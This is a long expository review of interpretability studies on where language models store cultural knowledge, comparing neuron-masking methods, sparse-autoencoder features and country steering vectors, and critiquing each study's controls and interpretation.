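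This seriously challenges the original result but doesn't settle the question. Namazifard and Galke used the base version of Gemma, without instruction tuning, and settings such as the length of the input texts may also have differed. Since the replication didn't reproduce the effect of pure neurons on perplexity, the neurons that didn't affect English answers may not be equivalent to those in the original study.

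### Scoring neurons by their effect on an answer

Yamamoto and colleagues also object to counting how often a neuron is active. CAPE counts a neuron with a negative activation as inactive, even though it can influence an answer. A text about a culture may also contain culturally relevant information at only a few tokens, whereas nearly every token carries information about the language.

Their own method, CULNIG, which Yamamoto and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, estimates how much each neuron contributes to a correct answer. Let n be the neuron's activation at one token and P the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. The score is the activation multiplied by the gradient, which is the rate at which P changes as n changes:

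s = n × ∂P/∂n

This approximates the effect of removing the neuron. Near the current activation, a straight line approximates the relation between n and P. Following that line down to an activation of zero gives

P(n = 0) ≈ P(n) − n × ∂P/∂n

so the loss in probability, P(n) − P(n = 0), is approximately s. For example, suppose P is 0.70, the activation is 2 and the gradient is 0.05. The score is 0.10, and the estimated probability without the neuron is 0.60. The estimate is poor if the relation curves sharply between 2 and 0.

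Removing neurons one at a time would require over a million runs per question for Gemma-3-12B, whereas a single calculation gives the gradients for all of them. However, each score applies to removing one neuron while the others stay unchanged. The effect of removing thousands together may not equal the sum of their individual effects, so the researchers still need to mask the selected neurons and test the model.

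For each question, Yamamoto and colleagues take a neuron's highest score across all tokens. They add up these scores over all questions, giving more weight to questions where the model assigns a high probability to the correct answer. The questions are multiple-choice items from BLEnD about food, work and sport. They reserve the items about education, family, and holidays and leisure for testing.

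A neuron could score highly for reasons unrelated to culture, such as helping the model select a letter from a list. The researchers therefore recalculate each neuron's score on the same items with the question deleted, leaving only the answer options and formatting instructions, and subtract the result from the original score.

The second control is needed because every BLEnD question names a country, so a neuron might score highly just by passing on the name. Yamamoto and colleagues built a dataset called CountryRC, short for Country Reading Comprehension, in which the answer is always a country named in a short passage. In one item, Matthew applies for internships in two countries, gets a reply from only one, and works there over the summer, and the model must say where he went. These questions require the model to keep track of a country's name but not to know anything about its culture,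 so the researchers discard neurons that score in the top 1 percent on them.

They call the neurons that score highly across the whole set of questions and pass both controls culture-general. To find culture-specific neurons, they calculate the scores separately for each country and add a filter based on the z-score, which shows how far a neuron's score for one country lies above its average for all 16:

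z = (score for the country − average score) ÷ standard deviation

They discard a neuron if z is below 0.5. If a neuron's average score is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.04, a score of 0.14 for Iran gives z = 3. A score of 0.04 for Azerbaijan gives z = 0.5, which also passes. This filter is lenient. If the scores followed a bell curve, a typical neuron would pass for about five of the 16 countries, so a neuron "specific" to one country scores above its average for that country but may also do so for others.

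### What the models lost

The researchers tested six instruction-tuned models with between 8 and 27 billion parameters. Culture-general neurons made up less than 1 percent of the neurons in each. In Gemma-3-12B, for example, 8,087 of about 1.13 million neurons were culture-general, counting units in both the MLP and the attention blocks. The table shows each model's score before and after masking these neurons. The average score after masking the same number of random neurons is in parentheses.

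| Model | BLEnD | CulturalBench | NormAd | WorldValuesBench | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 64.2 → 37.9 (63.6) | 78.1 → 62.0 (77.3) | 58.5 → 52.0 (57.6) | 64.1 → 58.5 (64.0) | 79.7 → 75.1 (79.2) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61.4 → 40.0 (62.2) | 81.3 → 69.8 (78.3) | 58.8 → 52.3 (57.2) | 64.5 → 61.0 (62.1) | 80.9 → 79.3 (78.4) |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.0 → 35.8 (65.5) | 76.9 → 57.1 (76.0) | 56.9 → 49.0 (56.3) | 65.2 → 60.7 (64.5) | 81.8 → 75.2 (80.9) |
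| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 → 32.2 (57.8) | 70.5 → 36.9 (67.3) | 47.7 → 37.7 (43.9) | 64.1 → 51.7 (61.6) | 76.7 → 52.0 (72.8) |
| Phi-4 | 63.9 → 35.1 (63.3) | 78.3 → 57.7 (76.9) | 59.7 → 51.8 (56.4) | 65.0 → 66.5 (61.8) | 80.4 → 70.6 (78.9) |
| Falcon3-10B | 58.0 → 35.5 (57.6) | 71.7 → 56.8 (71.1) | 55.3 → 48.8 (54.1) | 58.0 → 59.2 (57.4) | 79.7 → 71.9 (78.9) |

On BLEnD, the scores fell by 21 to 30 percentage points, to within 15 points of the 25 percent expected from guessing. The neurons were found using questions about food, work and sport, but the test questions cover other topics, so the effect isn't limited to those three. The models also became worse at answering short open questions in each country's own language. Gemma-3-12B's score dropped from 51.1 to 42.8 percent, compared with 49.1 percent after random masking. The effect on WorldValuesBench, which tests predictions of survey answers,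 was less consistent. Only three of the six models lost significantly more than they did under random masking, and the scores of Phi-4 and Falcon3-10B rose.

The results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, make it harder to call the neurons cultural. Masking them lowered scores significantly more than random masking did in five of the six models, and Llama-3.1-8B lost almost 25 points. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that some of the questions involve culture, such as one about which island country ferrets are popular in. But Llama's loss is nearly as large as its 28-point loss on BLEnD, so the neurons in that model may support factual recall more generally.

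The two other main comparison tasks can't rule this out. QNLI involves judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and MRPC involves judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The models' performance mostly stayed steady on both, but neither task requires them to recall facts. A better comparison would include questions that require factual knowledge with little connection to culture, such as chemistry or astronomy.

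Random masking is also a weak control. CULNIG selects neurons that strongly influence the correct answer, while many random neurons may have hardly any influence. To test whether the damage is specific to culture, researchers could mask neurons that score equally high on another kind of factual question and check whether the model gets worse at cultural questions.

Some of this evidence comes from masking culture-specific neurons, which affects countries differently. Yamamoto and colleagues masked the neurons specific to each of eight countries in turn, ranked all 16 BLEnD cultures by how much their scores fell, and averaged the ranks over the six models. The target country always had the highest average rank. Masking Chinese or South Korean neurons lowered that country's own score most in every model. Iranian neurons were less selective, and Iran's average rank was only 3.5.

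The researchers also report that masking a country's neurons affects related cultures. Effects are larger on average within groups of countries that share a region or language, so the pattern isn't entirely accidental, but individual pairs of countries are weak evidence for it. Masking Mexican neurons affected Spain more than any country except Mexico, but Spain was also the second most affected country when they masked Chinese neurons. Its average rank was 3.67 with Chinese neurons and 3.83 with Mexican neurons, where a lower number means more affected. Spain's score may simply be easy to disrupt. Masking South Korean neurons affected China, Indonesia, Spain and Mexico more than North Korea. On NormAd, which tests etiquette, no clear pattern by country appeared.

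### Why the two methods disagree

The neurons CULNIG identifies cluster in the MLP blocks of the shallow to middle layers. In Gemma-3-12B, which has 48 layers, layer 13 contains the most culture-general neurons, followed by layers 12 and 14. The neurons Namazifard and Galke identified are mainly in the upper layers. The choice of model doesn't explain this difference, because Yamamoto and colleagues found Chinese neurons in deeper layers when they applied CAPE to the same version of Gemma.

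The scoring rule explains at least part of it. When the researchers changed CULNIG to average a neuron's scores over all tokens instead of taking the highest, and kept the model, questions and filters the same, the selected neurons lay mainly in the very shallow and very deep layers. Masking them lowered Gemma's BLEnD score only from 64.2 to 59.5. CAPE also averages over tokens, since it depends on how often a neuron is active throughout a text. Averaging favours neurons that are involved at many tokens, and processing a particular language continues from token to token.

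The datasets and outcome measures shift the results in the same direction. In MUREL, the culture and the language change together, and perplexity depends on how well the model predicts every token of a Persian or Danish text. Earlier research suggests that models convert information into words of the output language in their upper layers, so damage there could raise perplexity without affecting cultural knowledge. BLEnD's multiple-choice questions are all in English and require only a one-letter answer, so switching off neurons that produce Danish words makes little difference. Nobody has tested every combination of scoring rule, dataset and outcome measure, so how much each contributes is unknown.

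Yamamoto and colleagues also tested whether it matters which part of the model is trained. They trained Gemma-3-12B on QNLI or MRPC, updating only about 10 percent of its parameters. At a moderate learning rate, updating the MLP layers with the most culture-general neurons lowered the model's cultural scores, while updating blocks with no such neurons had little effect. At a lower rate neither choice did much damage, and at a higher rate both did. The comparison supports the view that the middle MLP layers are important, but they may store facts of every kind, so it doesn't show that their role is specific to culture.

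The disagreement about shared neurons mostly comes from how culture neurons are defined. Namazifard and Galke's method keeps only the neurons with the lowest entropy. It would exclude a neuron equally active for all six cultures, which has the maximum entropy of 1.79, even if that neuron were essential for every culture. They report that no pure culture neuron is common to all six and conclude that cultural representations are highly specific. In the replication, the six sets of culture neurons total 7,373, or 1 percent of the model's MLP neurons, as expected if each selected neuron belonged to a single culture.

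CULNIG makes the opposite result likely because it adds up scores over questions about all 16 countries. A neuron can qualify by helping a little with many countries or a lot with a few. The top-scoring culture-general neuron in Gemma-3-12B had a positive score on only 29 percent of the questions, and those questions were spread over different topics and countries. The researchers conclude that it encodes pieces of knowledge and doesn't act as a general signal that a question is about culture. The full set may therefore be a large collection of neurons that each support scattered facts, with no single neuron for "culture".

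### Changing the language of the question, and keeping it fixed

Researchers can separate culture from language by varying them independently. In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked the same BLEnD questions in several combinations, such as questions about China and the United States, each in both Chinese and English. Averaged over eight models, answers about China scored 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English, and answers about Indonesia scored 15.7 points higher in Indonesian. But answers about Iran scored about one point lower in Persian.

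To explain the advantage, Ying and colleagues identify the neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold at any token of the model's answer. They compare these neurons across answers to the same question in two languages. If a Chinese answer activates 1,000 such neurons and the English answer activates 700 of them, the other 300 are counted as specialized, a share of 30 percent. This share tended to be higher for questions about the language's own culture than for questions about the United States. The researchers suggest this difference could explain the better answers.

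A larger share of specialized neurons might also result from better answers in Chinese rather than cause them. If the model names the right Chinese snack in Chinese and a wrong one in English, the two answers are about different snacks and should involve different neurons. When both answers about an American snack are correct, more of the neurons should overlap. Comparing only questions that the model answers correctly in both languages would help separate the two explanations.

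In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, multiple-choice questions about photographs from 25 cultural groups. They kept the language fixed by asking every question in English. One photograph shows tilgul, an Indian sweet made of sesame and jaggery, and the model has to choose the festival at which people eat it. The researchers used half of the questions to find culture-sensitive neurons and the other half to test the effect of switching them off.

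They compared several ways of selecting 1 percent of the MLP neurons. One uses entropy, much as CAPE does. Their own method, Contrastive Activation Margin, assigns each neuron to the group for which it is most often active. The neuron's margin is the difference between its activation rate for that group and its rate for the runner-up. If a neuron is active on 30 percent of the tokens for Brazil and 22 percent for the next group, its margin is 8 points. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions about the group whose neurons were switched off and on questions about the other groups.

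| Model | Entropy, same group | Entropy, other groups | Margin, same group | Margin, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.56 | +0.61 | −5.52 | −0.64 |
| Pangea-7B | −0.74 | −0.37 | −4.33 | −0.72 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −4.43 | −4.44 | −1.39 | −0.63 |

With the language fixed, the entropy method hardly distinguished between cultures. It had little effect in two models and affected all groups equally in LLaVA. This fits Yamamoto and colleagues' suspicion that the method mainly detects language when languages differ, though images, smaller datasets and a slightly different selection procedure could also have weakened it. The margin method did find neurons that mattered more for their own group, at least in Qwen and Pangea. Because every prompt was in English, the prompt's language can't explain this difference.

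The photographs may still contain other cues, such as landscapes or signs in a local script. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that their test is closer to measuring visual knowledge about cultures than culture as people practise it through language. The effects are less clear within a country. When the researchers divided India by language, switching off the neurons selected for Marathi raised accuracy on the Marathi questions by four points, but there are only 101 of these questions, so the change amounts to four answers.

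The layers varied here as well, so these studies don't establish a single location for culture neurons. In LLaVA, selecting neurons by how far their activity for a group differs from the average picked mostly neurons in layers 15 to 24, while the margin method picked relatively more from layers 0 to 6. Zhao and colleagues say the culture-sensitive neurons are concentrated in the middle to late layers in their introduction, but in the early to middle layers in their results.

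### What a lower score shows

If masking a set of neurons lowers a model's score on a test, the model needs at least some of those neurons to reach that score, but which neurons it needs depends on the test. Yamamoto and colleagues selected 8,087 neurons in Gemma-3-12B using BLEnD, then repeated the search using NormAd and selected 7,989. The two sets shared 1,347 neurons, about a sixth of each, while fewer than 100 would be expected by chance. Masking the neurons found only with NormAd lowered the score on new NormAd scenes from 55.4 to 50.5 percent, but lowered the BLEnD score only from 64.2 to 62.2 percent. The model thus relies on partly different neurons for etiquette, which NormAd tests, and for everyday facts, which BLEnD tests.

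A neuron may carry cultural information even if masking it makes no difference, because other neurons can supply the same information. The size of a drop also isn't enough to tell what a neuron represents. The neuron most specific to Iran had a positive score on only 38 percent of the questions about Iran and also scored highly on questions about Azerbaijan. It could help represent a food or custom common to both countries, or something unrelated to culture that happens to help with those questions. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

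The CountryRC control shows most clearly that a neuron can be necessary for answering cultural questions without encoding cultural knowledge. When Yamamoto and colleagues left the control out, masking the selected neurons reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the CountryRC passages from 100 percent to zero, and Phi-4's to 0.13 percent. With the control, the two models scored 96 and 100 percent respectively after masking. Without it, the selected sets included neurons that the models needed to report which country a passage mentioned. Models also need that ability to answer BLEnD questions reliably, so those neurons counted as important for cultural questions, even though the passages about Matthew's internship require no cultural knowledge.

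## Breaking activations into features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so some researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction that can involve thousands of neurons and ideally corresponds to one concept, such as Indian food. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features.

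### Why neurons mix concepts, and how an autoencoder separates them

The superposition hypothesis is a common explanation for mixed neurons. It holds that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). Because there are more directions than neurons, the directions overlap, and each neuron takes part in many of them.

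Suppose an invented model has two neurons and three features: tea with direction (1, 0), Turkey with (0, 1) and olive oil with (0.6, 0.8). A text about olive oil might have the activation (1.2, 1.6), which is twice the olive-oil direction. A text about tea could also give the first neuron a value of 1.2, so this neuron alone can't distinguish the two topics.

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present in an activation x, and the decoder adds up the features' directions to rebuild it:

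z = f(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

Here W, b and c are learned, and f typically sets negative values to zero. Each z is the strength of a feature, each d is its direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction. In the standard version, training minimises

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the penalty for using features. In the example, the autoencoder can rebuild (1.2, 1.6) exactly, either with olive oil at strength 2 or with tea at 1.2 and Turkey at 1.6. The strengths add up to 2 in the first case and 2.8 in the second, so the penalty favours olive oil even if the text is about Turkish tea.

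Korznikov and colleagues tested how often autoencoders find the right features by building artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in these activations. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the best recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If the same happens in real models, an autoencoder is more likely to find a feature for American sport than one for a custom that few texts mention.

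Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they kept some weights at or near random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour, while the ordinary ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. A readable description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature plays a real part in the model's processing.

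Language also makes cultural features harder to find. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English represent features specific to other languages weakly or not at all. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues measure how strongly each feature is tied to a single language and find that some have strong ties to one. These features, like language neurons, could be mistaken for cultural ones.

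### Building a profile of each country

Khanuja and colleagues used SAE features to build what they call Cultural Embeddings. They ran publicly available autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on the statements about 22 countries from their probing test. This time they kept the country names in the CANDLE statements, which make up about half of the total.

For each statement, they record the highest strength that each feature reaches at any token. They then calculate the mutual information between a feature's strength A and the country label C:

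I(A; C) = sum over all a and c of P(a, c) × log[P(a, c) ÷ (P(a) × P(c))]

The mutual information between a feature's strength and the country is zero if the feature behaves identically for every country, and it rises the better the feature's strength predicts the country. Khanuja and colleagues rank the features from all layers together by mutual information and keep the top features that account for 10 percent of the total. They use the same features for every country. A country's prototype lists the average strength of each of these features over that country's statements.

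Their toy example, which uses invented data, has three statements about Japan, three about the United States and three about the United Kingdom. The table gives the strength of four features in each country's three statements.

| Country | Rice | Baseball | Tea | Breakfast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 8, 6, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 7 |
| United States | 0, 0, 0 | 7, 6, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 7 |
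| United Kingdom | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 7, 0 | 0, 0, 7 |

Identifying one of three equally common countries takes 1.58 bits of information. If each feature is treated as either on or off, rice and baseball each supply 0.46 bits and tea supplies 0.31. Breakfast supplies none because it is equally active for all three countries, so the method drops it. With the remaining features in the order rice, baseball, tea, the country prototypes are (4.67, 0, 1.67) for Japan, (0, 4.33, 0) for the United States and (0, 0, 5) for the United Kingdom.

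The next step is centring, which removes whatever the countries have in common. The average of the three prototypes is (1.56, 1.44, 2.22). Subtracting it gives

- Japan: (3.11, −1.44, −0.56)
- United States: (−1.56, 2.89, −2.22)
- United Kingdom: (−1.56, −1.44, 2.78)

Suppose the model replies "A warm cup of tea", and the reply's features are (0, 0, 8). After centring, this becomes (−1.56, −1.44, 5.78). The cosine score measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical:

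cosine = (sum of the products of matching components) ÷ (product of the two lengths)

For the United Kingdom, this is 20.56 ÷ (6.16 × 3.50), or 0.955. Japan scores −0.279 and the United States −0.598, so the reply counts as British. Japan's score is negative even though one of its statements mentions tea, because its average tea strength (1.67) is below the three-country average (2.22).

The score wrongly counts a reply without any cultural content as American. With the same numbers, a reply that activates none of the three features has the centred vector (−1.56, −1.44, −2.22) and scores 0.26 for the United States, −0.14 for Japan and −0.16 for the United Kingdom. This happens because the American prototype has the weakest features overall.

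### Anglophone defaults

Khanuja and colleagues applied the score to Gemma-2-9B's answers to creative-writing prompts that name no country, such as a request for a short story about a boy and his kite. Of these answers, 33.1 percent were closest to the American prototype and 26.9 percent to the British one. An even split among 22 countries would give each about 4.5 percent.

Some of the prompts, such as a request to explain photosynthesis to a five-year-old, hardly call for cultural content. If American and British statements activate the selected features relatively weakly, the score would assign neutral answers to those countries, as in the toy example. The 60 percent may therefore include both real Anglophone content and answers with no clear culture. Arif and colleagues found that naming the United States changed the activations of three other models less than naming any other country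 did, which makes a real default more plausible, at least for the United States.

### Features that receive their names afterwards

Khanuja and colleagues looked up the selected features on Neuronpedia, a website with automatically generated descriptions of features. In Gemma-2-9B, Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share a feature described as olives and olive oil production. A tea feature is active for 18 of the 22 countries, most strongly for England, China and Turkey. Other features stand out for one country, such as Indian cuisine, governance in Japan, and sanctions for Russia. The sanctions feature suggests that some features reflect what English-language texts report about a country more than how its people live.

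Khanuja and colleagues describe a progression from mainly lexical markers in layers 0 to 15, such as a feature for the word "Indian" in layer 3, to richer information about food, institutions and international politics in layers 33 to 41. Their catalogue of features fits this progression only loosely. It lists features for Mexican cuisine in layer 9 and Italian cuisine in layers 10 and 12, while one of the features most specific to the United States, in layer 38, responds to references to "American".

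The descriptions are uncertain because researchers train an autoencoder without telling it which concepts to find, and interpret its features afterwards. According to *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), they do this by looking for the inputs that activate a feature most strongly or by intervening on it. A description based on the strongest examples may not fit the many texts that activate the feature weakly. Khanuja and colleagues list an early feature for Australia whose description is about India, and one for Thailand whose description is about African countries. Either these descriptions are wrong or the features respond to something broader than the descriptions cover.

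Khanuja and colleagues also find that features for British people and institutions are much less active than average on statements about East Asia. They interpret this as evidence that the model represents a culture partly through the absence of features associated with distant cultures. But a feature that simply detects references to Britain would also be inactive on a statement about Japan, so its activation there would be below the average for all countries.

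The country labels affect which features the method selects. Mutual information is high for any feature whose activation differs between labels, whether it responds to a custom, a common topic or the country's name. Khanuja and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B by repeating the selection with only the CANDLE statements, all of which name the country. Layer 0, where activations mostly reflect individual words, accounted for 14.11 percent of the selected features, compared with 0.17 percent when they included the statements written by GPT-4.1. Only 888 of the 4,473 features selected from CANDLE alone were also selected from the full data. The highest-ranked features were largely the same, but most of the others depended on the dataset.

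The method would return a set of "cultural" features even if none of the features had anything to do with culture, because its cutoff is a share of the total mutual information, and chance differences between the statements add to that total. For Gemma-2-9B, the smaller autoencoders contain about 16,000 features at each of 42 layers, which creates many opportunities for chance associations. Repeating the selection with shuffled country labels would show how much mutual information arises by chance.

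Researchers can also check whether a feature stays active when a text changes but its cultural meaning does not. Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026) test culturally selective sparse features this way, using paraphrases and different task formats. For example, paraphrasing can show whether a feature for a Thai festival depends on one particular phrase, and switching from multiple-choice questions to open writing can show whether it depends on the question format. Neither test can distinguish a feature for Thai culture from one for festivals in general, so researchers also need texts about festivals elsewhere.

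### Steering with many features at once

Khanuja and colleagues use the prototypes to steer the model as well. They subtract the average prototype of all other countries from that of the target country, which gives a difference δ for every selected feature. They multiply each feature's direction by its δ and add up the results to get a steering vector v, which they apply in the usual way with strength α:

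v = δ₁d₁ + δ₂d₂ + …

In the toy data, δ for the United Kingdom is (−2.33, −2.17, 4.17), so steering towards the United Kingdom adds the tea direction and subtracts the rice and baseball directions. *YaPO* (2026) trains the vector in the autoencoder's feature space instead of calculating it from averages. Khanuja and colleagues apply their vectors at every layer, or at every fourth layer when memory is limited.

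They compared the steered answers with answers to prompts that included "I am from" followed by the country. Two language models judged which answer represented the culture more faithfully and which contained rarer cultural concepts. Disagreements counted as ties. The best configuration was Gemma-2-9B with the smaller autoencoders. In that configuration, steering without naming the country won 48 percent of the comparisons on faithfulness and lost 24 percent. On rarity, it won 53 percent and lost 17 percent. When the steered model's prompt also named the country, it won 55 percent on faithfulness and 59 percent on rarity against the prompt alone. Gains in rarity were more consistent across models than gains in faithfulness. Even Gemma-2-2B won 37 percent of the rarity comparisons and lost 29 percent.

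Steering alone won 19 of 25 faithfulness comparisons for Thailand and lost three, but for Egypt it won only five and lost 11. When the prompt also named Egypt, steering won 13 and lost five. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the Egyptian vector carries relevant knowledge but doesn't identify the country well enough on its own.

They also interpret the gains as a sign that the model already knows things about countries such as Thailand that it doesn't use by default. This is plausible because the intervention doesn't train the model further. However, the judges' scores don't establish that the rarer content is true. When the model was steered towards India and asked to review an imaginary gadget, it described a "Spiritual Plasma Cooker" with a turmeric aroma, and the judges gave the review 6 out of 10 for rarity. When the prompt named India, the model's review of a tea maker got 2.

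Stereotyped stories can also score higher for faithfulness. For Egypt, the prompt alone produced a story that scored 5, about a boy called Youssef with a red and gold kite. Adding steering produced a story that scored 6, in which the narrator, Ka-Ra, had a wooden kite decorated with hieroglyphs and an image of the god Horus.

The choice of steering strength may have inflated the results. For each country, Khanuja and colleagues chose the smallest α that kept the text fluent and made the steered answers score higher for culture than the answers to the prompt naming the country. If they used the same prompts to choose α and to make the final comparison, they partly selected for the result they report. They also compared steering with prompting, but not with steering by a vector built from random features or from an ordinary difference between average activations. Their comparisons show that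 steering can change the answers, but not that using an autoencoder to separate the activations into features makes steering work better.

Khanuja and colleagues also report that steering reduces the Anglophone default. They measure this with an index that is zero when answers are spread evenly over the 22 countries. The index falls from 0.333 without any cue to 0.115 when the prompt names a country and to 0.051 with steering alone. But it uses the same features and prototypes as the steering vectors, so steering towards a prototype is likely to produce text that scores closer to it. The judges' comparisons are more independent evidence, despite their weaknesses.

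### A feature that predicts an answer without controlling it

Arif and colleagues tested single features on the narrower question of whether a model will resist a false cultural norm. They gave models a country and a false norm, such as the claim that people in Indonesia open gifts immediately. An answer resists the false norm if its advice still matches the documented norm. The researchers predicted resistance from the activation just before the answer. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen resisting case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-resisting one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

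In Llama-3.1-8B, the best single SAE feature reached an AUROC of 0.62, against 0.72 for all active features together and 0.78 for the full activation. The figures for Gemma-3-12B were 0.66, 0.79 and 0.83. The information is therefore spread over many directions, and the autoencoders lose some of it. At almost every layer, their reconstruction error was larger than the variation in activations between scenarios, so replacing every activation with the average would have produced a smaller error. Weak results for these features may therefore reflect the autoencoders' poor fit as well as the model itself.

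In Qwen-3.5-27B, by contrast, the best single feature from layer 34 onwards reached 0.83 to 0.87, close to the 0.91 to 0.92 for the full activation. When the prompt contained a false norm, the feature at layer 34 was active in 89 percent of the cases where the model resisted and in 37 percent of those where it did not.

The feature tracks whether Qwen is about to depart from the norm in the prompt, whether or not that norm is true. Arif and colleagues also checked prompts with a true norm, and the feature was active in 65 percent of the cases where the answer did not match the norm but only 17 percent of those where it did. It therefore does not specifically detect false claims about a culture, though the earlier figures alone might suggest that it does.

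To test whether the feature causes resistance, the researchers switched it off or on while Qwen generated 200 answers. For a feature with current strength z and direction d, they changed the activation to

h′ = h + (t − z)d

where t is the target strength, either zero or a high value from the feature's normal range. Without intervention, Qwen resisted in 46.2 percent of cases. Switching the feature off left the rate at 46.2 percent, and switching it on raised it to 49.5 percent. That was 3.5 points higher than with a random feature, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 7 points. Tripling the strength also gave 49.5 percent. The interventions changed the wording of at least 83 percent of the answers, so they did affect the model, but they had little influence on whether it resisted. Arif and colleagues conclude that many directions carry the response by these layers and that the single feature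 mostly reflects it.

This is compatible with the steering results from Khanuja and colleagues, who changed a large set of features together across many layers and measured how much cultural content appeared in creative writing. Arif and colleagues changed one feature and measured whether the model rejected a false claim. A large set of features may add Thai food and festivals to a story even if no single feature controls how the model uses its knowledge of Thailand. Comparing steering with only the ten highest-ranked features for each country to steering with ten random ones would show how much of the effect depends on a few features that researchers can name.

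## Steering a model towards a country, and telling culture from language

The feature-based vectors in the previous section combined many directions across many layers, but most researchers who steer towards a country use a single vector at a single layer, calculated from contrast pairs. The vector's content depends on how the two prompts in each pair differ, so whether it separates culture from language depends on how researchers write the prompts. Namazifard and Galke instead tried to separate the two by subtracting one set of neurons from another.

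### The explicit–implicit localization gap

Veselovsky and colleagues built their vectors to narrow what they call the explicit–implicit localization gap. An explicit prompt names the country, for example with the sentence "I live in Turkey". An implicit prompt leaves the sentence out, so that only its language hints at the country. The gap is

gap = share of local answers to explicit prompts − share of local answers to implicit prompts

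If a model chooses the Turkish option in 90 percent of explicit prompts and 55 percent of implicit ones, the gap is 35 points. Veselovsky and colleagues report a 35-point gap for Gemma-2-9B, a 22-point gap for the larger Gemma-2-27B, and gaps above 10 points for most of the models they tested.

Their benchmark contains 11,974 two-option questions about Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Most pair a local option with an American one:

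- 3,854 questions about names ("Which of the following names is most likely to be my name?", with Sergey and Bill as options)
- 3,380 questions about the city where the user probably lives
- 3,372 questions about food, drink, traditions and laws, which OpenAI's o1-preview wrote
- 1,368 questions adapted from CulturalBench, from which GPT-4o removed the country names

In the steering experiments, naming the country raised the share of local answers by 57.4 points on the city questions, 30.2 on names, 22.9 on the o1 questions and 10.8 on CulturalBench. A user who says "I live in Turkey" has almost told the model whether they live in Istanbul or Chicago, so the large increase for cities is weak evidence of how much cultural knowledge the model leaves unused. The much smaller CulturalBench increase is more relevant.

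The scoring also assumes that a prompt's language identifies one country. Someone who writes in Bengali may live in India, and someone who writes in French may live in Senegal, so a model that doesn't commit to Bangladesh or France isn't necessarily making a mistake. Without context, GPT-4o gave no valid answer to 63.8 percent of the city questions and 31.9 percent of the name questions. Veselovsky and colleagues attribute such failures to a tendency to refuse, which is reasonable when a model is asked where a stranger lives. Gemma-2-9B almost always answered, so refusals don't explain its gap.

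A gap can also shrink because the explicit score falls. *YaPO* therefore combines a relative version of the gap with the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is high only if both are high. Scores of 90 and 55 percent have a harmonic mean of 68.3 percent, while two scores of 72.5 percent, which have the same ordinary average, have a harmonic mean of 72.5 percent.

### Using patching to choose the layers

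Before steering, Veselovsky and colleagues used activation patching to find the layers where the local answer forms. They copied activations from translated questions into the English originals. They also ran an explicit version, in which both prompts were in the same language but only the one they copied from named the country.

The results varied by layer in the same way in both versions. When an early layer was patched, later layers overwrote the copied information with information from the target prompt. Patching a late layer made the model produce the source prompt's answer label. Patching a middle layer, from about 23 to 30, made the model more likely to choose the local option while keeping the target prompt's labels. This effect was weaker when the source differed only in language.

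Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism may handle both kinds of cue. The explicit version shows that the effect doesn't require a change of language, since both prompts are in the same language. But the matching layers could also be where the model chooses between any two options. If adding "I am allergic to fish" changed the answer to a question about two dishes, and patching identified the same layers, those layers would not be specific to culture.

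### Two vectors for the same country

In their steering experiments, Veselovsky and colleagues removed the option numbers and started the reply with "My guess is" so that the model wrote out its chosen option in full. They added the vector at one layer, and only at newly generated tokens.

They built a translation vector from translated questions and their English originals, and a context vector from questions with and without the country's name. As in the earlier Turkish example, both vectors contain the culture, but only the translation vector contains the language. The table shows the percentage of local answers to implicit prompts. For the United States, the translation vector runs in reverse, from the other languages towards English.

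| Country | No steering | Translation vector | Context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.8 | 69.6 | 73.9 |
| France | 54.7 | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| Russia | 53.2 | 61.4 | 79.3 |
| Turkey | 55.9 | 65.4 | 76.3 |
| United States | 51.8 | 62.1 | 69.5 |

The context vector raised the score by 16 points on average, about twice as much as the translation vector, even though the comparison used the layer and strength that worked best for the translation vector. Language therefore gives the model some information about the country, but naming the country gives it more. Context vectors built only from English prompts also increased local answers in the other languages, so they can't work by pushing the model towards a language such as Turkish. Subtracting them made the answers more American.

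The next table compares three context vectors by type of question. The researchers built the first two from all four question sets, using English prompts for the first and translated prompts for the second. They built the third from the name questions alone.

| Questions | No country named | English vector | Translated vector | Names vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6 | 68.5 | 79.7 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
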